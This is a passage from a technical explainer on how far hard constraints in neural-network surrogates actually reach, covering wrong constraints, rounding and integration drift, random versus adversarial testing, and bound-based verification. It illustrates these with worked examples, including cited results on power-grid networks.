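where z is the gap in standard deviations and ν, the degrees of freedom, is larger when more data support the covariance. In the pipe with ν = 10, the factor is about 1 for a total of 10 and 3.5 for a total of 20. Since it scales the variances and covariances together, the total remains certain. But the first flow's standard deviation rises only from 0.9 to 1.7, far too little for an error of 8.6. The method corrects for a misjudged covariance and still assumes that the law is true.

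A learned tolerance helps when the law is slightly wrong throughout the data. The network can then relax the law everywhere, but it cannot adjust for a single faulty meter reading.

For slope constraints, Agrell suggests checking the probability that the unconstrained model already has the right signs. A low probability may mean that a constraint is wrong, but true constraints can also give one. In the robot-arm test, where the constraints were true, the probability was about 4 × 10⁻³⁴. The model had to get the signs of 80 slopes right at once, which is extremely unlikely even with a fair chance of getting each one right. Agrell also prefers a model that fails visibly when the data contradict the constraint, because the failure shows that something is wrong.

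All the checks based on the size of the correction miss errors that still satisfy the law. If the true flows are 5 and 5 and the network predicts 8 and 2, the total is still 10, as the law requires, so the correction is zero and nothing widens the variances.

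## How far does a hard guarantee reach, and how can it be checked?

A hard guarantee covers only the condition the designer wrote down. For example, a network built to balance the flows in a branching pipe can still predict the wrong flow in individual branches. The condition itself may be wrong, a computer satisfies it only up to a tolerance, and a later step in the calculation can break it. Other constraints are hard to build into a layer, so someone has to check the finished network instead.

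### Wrong models and wrong constraints

A guarantee applies to the model, which may differ from the system it replaces. Suppose a surrogate is built so that any deviation x from rest decays at least as fast as under dx/dt = −x, and therefore always settles at zero. If the true rate can differ from the surrogate's by up to 0.1, the real system may settle as far as 0.1 from zero. Bae, Roh and Choi (2025), in *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems*, prove a similar result for networks that estimate a machine's hidden state from its measurements. The estimate converges to within some distance of the true state, and that distance depends on the learned model's errors. The proof assumes a bound on those errors, which a finite set of measurements cannot establish for every input.

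The constraint itself can also be false. Take a boat that rights itself from a small tilt but capsizes from a large one. If x is the tilt, scaled so that the tipping point is at 1, a simple model is

dx/dt = −x + x³

A designer who believes that the boat always recovers might require x² to shrink at a rate of at least x², which means dx/dt ≤ −x/2 for positive x. At the tipping point the true rate is 0, but the constrained model can return at most −0.5. At x = 1.2 the real boat tips further at a rate of 0.53, while the model predicts that it recovers at a rate of at least 0.6.

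Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, show that this error is general. Paths that start on the boundary of the region from which a system recovers stay on that boundary. An energy function that is constant on the boundary therefore cannot decrease there, but the constraint requires it to. Their layer uses a condition that weakens to zero at the boundary, and it learns the boundary from observed paths.

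The harm from a wrong constraint depends on how wrong it is and whether the data can override it. Data cannot override a hard constraint, which is why a false limit raised KKT-HardNet's error about thirtyfold. In *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026) tested a milder mistake, using a penalty instead of a hard constraint. They penalised a network if its average response to two inputs did not follow a given kind of curve. The true curve was half a sine wave, and they supplied a sum of three faster waves, which can match it to within about 9% of its height. The penalised network still had a lower error than the unconstrained one with 300, 150 and 50 training examples.

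Limits can also contradict each other at some inputs. Suppose a pump must deliver at least 6 units to meet demand, but its pipe can carry at most 4. Min and Azizan assume that this never happens. If it does, their HardNet formula still returns a number, without warning. It adds the shortfall and subtracts the excess, so a raw output of 0 becomes 6, 10 becomes 4, and 5 stays at 5, which breaks both limits. A program using HardNet can detect the conflict by comparing each lower limit with its upper limit before applying the formula. With more limits than outputs, the program has to solve a small optimisation problem to find out whether any permitted output exists.

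Learned constraints need more care. In the networks that Harting and colleagues study, the coefficients of the constraint are the slopes of a learned energy function, which are all zero at the resting point. The projection formula would divide by zero there.

### Tolerance and rounding

In single precision, numbers near 10 are about 0.000001 apart, so if the pipe's inflow is 10, the completed outflows add up to it only to within about that much. One such error is harmless, but over a rollout of a million steps with one rounding per step, the total could be off by 0.5 if every rounding went the same way, and by about 0.0003 if the directions were random.

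A layer that searches for a permitted point also leaves whatever violation remains when it stops, as Πnet does after a fixed number of rounds. The physical size of a given tolerance depends on the units, and many programs rescale each output to have a standard deviation of 1. If a flow has a standard deviation of 500 kg per hour, a tolerance of 0.001 in the rescaled units is 0.5 kg per hour.

The next calculation can magnify a small error left in a network's output. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from power grids, where engineers measure voltages and currents as multiples of reference values. The current through a line depends on the voltage difference between its ends, and for one very short line the multiplier is 5,000. A voltage error of 0.01 therefore becomes a current error of about 50 times the reference current.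 Even a tolerance of 0.0001 would leave an error of half the reference current.

If an inequality sets a ceiling of 1 and the solver's tolerance is 0.001, the designer can give the solver a ceiling of 0.999 so that the result stays within the original limit. This doesn't work for an equality, which leaves no room for a margin.

### Between the grid points

Some layers enforce a law on a grid, such as the layer of Baez and colleagues, which fixes the sum of a field over 256 points. The sum can be exact while the integral is wrong. In an extreme case, the field 1 + cos(2π·256·x) equals 2 at the 256 grid points x = 0, 1/256, ..., 255/256, but its true average between 0 and 1 is 1. Smooth fields have much smaller errors, but the guarantee does not ensure that the field is smooth.

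Slopes have the same problem. The curve

y = x + 0.5·sin(2πx)

has a slope of 4.14 at every whole number, and its values there rise steadily: 0, 1, 2 and so on. Halfway between them its slope is −2.14.

A grid check becomes a proof if there is a known limit on how fast the slope can change. If the grid points are a distance h apart, and the slope is at least m at each of them and changes at a rate of at most K, then the slope is at least m − K·h/2 everywhere. For K = 20 and m = 0.1, a spacing of 0.01 is enough to prove that the slope is never negative, which takes about 100 points over a range of length 1. As with penalty points, the number of points needed multiplies with each additional input.

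### Losing a law one step at a time

A weight on a spring has a position x and a velocity v. In suitable units,

dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −x

The system's energy is proportional to x² + v². The rate of change of x² + v² is 2xv − 2vx, which is zero, so x² + v² stays equal to a constant C and the point (x, v) moves around a circle. A designer could build this rule into a network so that its predicted rates always point along the circle.

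But a program has to move in finite steps. The simplest method, Euler's, multiplies the current rates by a short time h and adds the result to the state. This gives x + hv and v − hx, and

(x + hv)² + (v − hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + v²)

Although the rates obey the law at every step, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + h² from any starting point, because a straight step along the tangent always ends outside the circle. With h = 0.01, the energy is 10.5% too high after 1,000 steps and about 22,000 times its correct value after 100,000.

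Better methods drift more slowly. The classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method loses about h⁶/72 of the energy per step. With h = 0.1, that adds up to 0.014% over 10,000 steps.

The remedy is to impose the condition on the state at every step as well as learning its rate:

d(x, v)/dt = network(x, v) and x² + v² − C = 0

This is a differential-algebraic equation, the kind DAE-HardNet handles. One way to solve it is to take an ordinary step and then move to the nearest point that satisfies the condition. From (1, 0) with h = 0.1, Euler's method gives (1, −0.1), whose energy is 1.01. Dividing both numbers by √1.01 gives (0.9950, −0.0995), which is back on the circle. For other conditions, the program uses Newton's method.

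The projected point still lags behind the true one, (0.9950, −0.0998), by 0.00033 radians. The lag grows by this amount at every step, so after 10,000 steps it is 3.3 radians, slightly more than half a turn. The predicted weight then has exactly the right energy but is on the opposite side of the circle from the true one.

Pal, Edelman and Rackauckas (2025) tested this projection on learned dynamics in *Semi-Explicit Neural DAEs*. They trained networks on short paths (6 to 25 time units in the examples below) and then ran them for 1,000 units. The table compares a penalty on the constraint, a stabilised network and projection at every step.

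| System | State error: penalty | State error: stabilised | State error: projected | Constraint error: penalty | Constraint error: stabilised | Constraint error: projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on a spring | diverged | 0.27 | 0.29 | diverged | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Two bodies in orbit | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Spinning rigid body | 1.35 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.004 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

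Projection reduced the constraint error by many orders of magnitude, but the state error on the spring was still 29%. On the orbit, the penalised network predicted the state more accurately than the projected one, although the errors varied so much that this is weak evidence. The orbit constraint covered only angular momentum. A real orbit also conserves energy, so a network could satisfy the constraint while the orbit changed shape.

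*Stabilized Neural Differential Equations for Learning Dynamics with Explicit Constraints* (2023) adds a pull of strength γ towards the constraint to the predicted rates. On the circle, Euler's method with step size h raises the energy by a fraction h per unit of time, and the pull lowers it by γ times the excess. The energy therefore settles too high by a fraction of about h/γ, or 1% for h = 0.01 and γ = 1. A stronger pull reduces this offset but requires shorter steps or a slower method.

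Stochastic Lifestyle's *Machine learning with hard constraints*, a blog post about the same research, explains why the projected errors are not exactly zero. Double-precision numbers carry a relative error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the solver can typically reduce a violation to about 10⁻¹². The post also describes conditions that a solver cannot use as written. For example, a pendulum's rod has a fixed length, so x² + y² = L², but the unknown force in the rod does not appear in this equation. Differentiating the equation twice brings the force in, but a solver that enforces only the second derivative lets small errors in the length build up, and in the simulated example the rod keeps getting longer. The fix is to also enforce the original equation and its first derivative, in place of two of the differential equations.

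The condition holds only at the ends of each step. If a program draws a straight line between two points on the circle that are 0.1 radians apart, the energy at the line's midpoint is 0.25% too low.

*Physics-Constrained Neural Surrogate for Domain Growth Prediction in Systems with Conserved Kinetics* (2026) describes a network that advances a separating mixture by 100 simulation steps at a time. As with energy, the mixture's overall composition changed during rollouts when only the training loss enforced conservation, and projecting each output kept it constant.

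### Random tests and chosen inputs

The easiest check is to run the network at many random inputs and count violations. If the true violation rate were p, the chance of finding none in 10,000 independent draws would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% at p = 0.0003. So if 10,000 draws produce no violations, we can say with 95% confidence that the network violates the constraint at no more than about 0.03% of inputs. For n draws without a violation, the upper bound is roughly 3/n. A surrogate that passes the 10,000-draw test could still break the constraint about 300 times in a million queries.

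The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way. An optimiser that searches a surrogate's inputs chooses them very differently, as in the example of the engine with negative emissions. The inputs must also be newly drawn for each test. If a designer retrains a network until it passes on a particular set of 10,000 inputs, passing on that set no longer proves much.

Checking a network at sampled points can miss large errors. In *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023) used random points to measure how badly a published PINN broke the diffusion-sorption equation, which describes how contaminants spread through groundwater. The largest error they found was 0.0011 with 10,000 points and 21.09 with a million.

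A search can find such points much faster than random draws. The program computes the gradient of the violation with respect to the inputs, moves the inputs a little in the direction that increases the violation, and repeats. Researchers call the result an adversarial input.

Suppose a surrogate outputs the average of its ten inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the output must not exceed 0.9. Only one in 3,628,800 random points (1/10!) breaks this limit, so 10,000 random points have a 99.7% chance of missing every violation. If they miss, a penalty computed at those points is zero and does not change the network. But the slope is positive in every input, so a search that follows it upward raises all ten together and soon reaches the corner where they all equal 1 and the output exceeds the limit by 0.1. A network with a hard output limit cannot exceed 0.9 at any point, although the same search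 can still find points where its output is within the limit but inaccurate.

A failed search proves nothing, because it may have stopped at a local peak. Ruling out violations requires a proof that covers every input.

### Bounds for a two-neuron network

Take the network

y = A − B, with A = max(0, x + 1) and B = max(0, x − 1)

for x between −2 and 2. The output is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 2 at x = 1 and stays there.

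Interval arithmetic passes a range through the network instead of a single number. If x is between −2 and 2, A is between 0 and 3 and B is between 0 and 1, so y is between −1 and 3. These bounds are correct but loose, because interval arithmetic treats A and B as independent although the same x determines both. For y to reach 3, A would have to be 3, which happens only at x = 2, while B was 0, which happens only up to x = 1. In a deep network, each layer starts from the loose ranges of the previous one, so the bounds quickly get looser.

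Linear bounds keep track of x. A never exceeds 0.75(x + 2), the straight line that joins its values at the two ends of the range. B is never below α(x − 1), for any α between 0 and 1. Therefore

y ≤ 0.75(x + 2) − α(x − 1)

The right side is a straight line, so its maximum is at one end of the range. The line equals 3α at x = −2 and 3 − α at x = 2. At α = 0.75 both equal 2.25, the lowest limit such a line can give. CROWN uses these lines with a quick rule for α, which sets it to 0 here and gives a limit of 3 again. Its successor, α-CROWN, adjusts α to tighten the limit.

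Exact search removes the remaining gap by splitting the problem wherever a unit switches on. Up to x = −1, both units are off and y = 0. Above x = −1, A is exactly x + 1, and with α = 1 the bound becomes (x + 1) − (x − 1) = 2. If the required limit were 2.5, linear bounds could prove it but intervals could not. Proving a limit of 2.1 requires the split. For a limit of 1.9, the search returns a counterexample such as x = 1.

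A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off units, so exact search slows down sharply as networks grow. A program that stops early reports "unknown", but the best bound it has found so far is still valid.

### Proofs about slopes

In the same network, A adds 1 to the slope when it is on, and B subtracts 1 when it is on. Interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1 for the slope, which is too wide to show that the curve never falls. But the slope is −1 only if B is on while A is off, which is impossible because x would have to be both above 1 and below −1. Searching the combinations of on and off units therefore proves that the curve never falls, although the network has a negative weight that the sign rules for monotone networks would forbid.

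In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), Xingchao Liu and colleagues train an ordinary ReLU network with a penalty on slopes of the wrong sign, then use exact search to look for any input where the slope is still wrong. If the search finds one, they raise the penalty and train again. The finished network is guaranteed to be monotonic, with no restrictions on its weights, but only over the range of inputs searched.

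A slope guarantee also makes other proofs easy. If the output never falls when any input rises, its largest value over a box of inputs is at the corner where every input is largest. Computing the output at that one corner gives a proven upper limit for the whole box.

Eiras and colleagues' method, ∂-CROWN, extends linear bounds to the error with which a PINN satisfies its equation. It encloses each activation slope in the network's derivatives between straight lines, carries the lines through the layers, and combines the results into a bound on the equation error. It also bounds the errors in the initial and boundary conditions. They obtained tight bounds for four equations, including Burgers' equation for shock waves and the groundwater equation.

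A network can have a small equation error and still give an inaccurate solution. For example, the solution of du/dt = u starting from u = 0 stays at zero, but a network whose equation error is 0.001 at every moment can be off by 0.001 × (e¹⁰ − 1), or about 22, at time 10. For stable systems, a small equation error keeps the solution error small.

### Worst cases on power grids

The most detailed results on real surrogates come from power grids, where a network replaces the calculation of the cheapest safe output for each generator. Venzke, Qu and colleagues used exact search on networks with 150 hidden units in *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020). Each network took the demand at every point of the grid, between 60% and 100% of its maximum, and predicted the output of all generators but one. Completion set the last generator's output so that supply always equalled demand, but nothing enforced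 the limits on generators and lines.

The table gives the largest violations in megawatts, first among 100,000 sampled demands and then over the whole range of demands, averaged over five networks per grid.

| Connection points | Generators, samples | Generators, worst case | Lines, samples | Lines, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
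| 118 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

The networks' average error was below 1% of the generators' range, yet the worst case of 998 MW is almost a quarter of the 118-point grid's maximum demand. The search returned actual inputs that produce these worst cases. On the 57-point grid, it proved that no demand in the range can overload a line. In 18 of 35 networks, the worst generator violation occurred at the generator whose output is set by completion, where the other generators' errors add up.

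The calculation took about five minutes per network on a laptop. To save time, Venzke and colleagues fixed the units that were always on or always off in the samples, more than half of the total. The search therefore excluded demands that would switch any of these units, so the true worst case could be higher.

The worst inputs lay at the edges of the demand range. On three of the grids, using the networks only between 68% and 92% of maximum demand cut every worst case to less than a fifth of its original size. So a network is much safer when it is trained on a wider range of demand than it will be used on.

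The full equations for alternating current contain products of voltages and currents, which make exact search far slower. Giraud and colleagues instead used the CROWN family of methods, with time limits of up to five minutes. Their grids had up to 793 connection points, and their networks had up to 750 hidden units. They trained each network twice, once with penalties on violations at the training inputs, and once with CROWN's bound on the worst case added to the loss as well. The bound can be used in training because it is a differentiable formula. The table shows violations as multiples of reference values, for the networks that predict all voltages.

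| Connection points | Generator power: largest in 5,000 tests, penalty only | Generator power: proven bound, penalty only | Generator power: proven bound, bound in loss | Voltage: proven bound, penalty only | Voltage: proven bound, bound in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.73 | 3.44 | 0.13 |
| 118 | 1.21 | 70.98 | 2.32 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 3.80 | 171.85 | 17.20 | 2.73 | 0.37 |
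| 793 | 0.75 | 3,820 | 4.66 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

A proven bound is an upper limit, so the true worst case lies between the largest violation found in tests and the bound. For the penalised network on the largest grid, that range is 0.75 to 3,820, so the bound gives no practical guarantee. Including the bound in the loss reduced it to 4.66 but left the largest violation in the tests almost unchanged, at 0.76. The reduction may come from fewer violations at untested inputs, a network whose bounds are easier to tighten, or both.

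Giraud and colleagues say they verified all the operating constraints, meaning they computed a bound on how far each could be violated. Only some of these bounds are zero. On the 57-point grid, they proved that no line exceeds its current limit. On the 793-point grid, the voltage could still be outside its limits by up to 0.35 of its normal value, which they acknowledge may be too much for practical use. Training that network took 28 hours instead of 20, and the match between predicted and actual demand at individual points fell from 89.5% to 84.9%.

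They are less worried about the remaining generator violations, because an operator can clip a generator's output to its limits but can't directly clip voltages and line currents, which follow from the physics of the grid.
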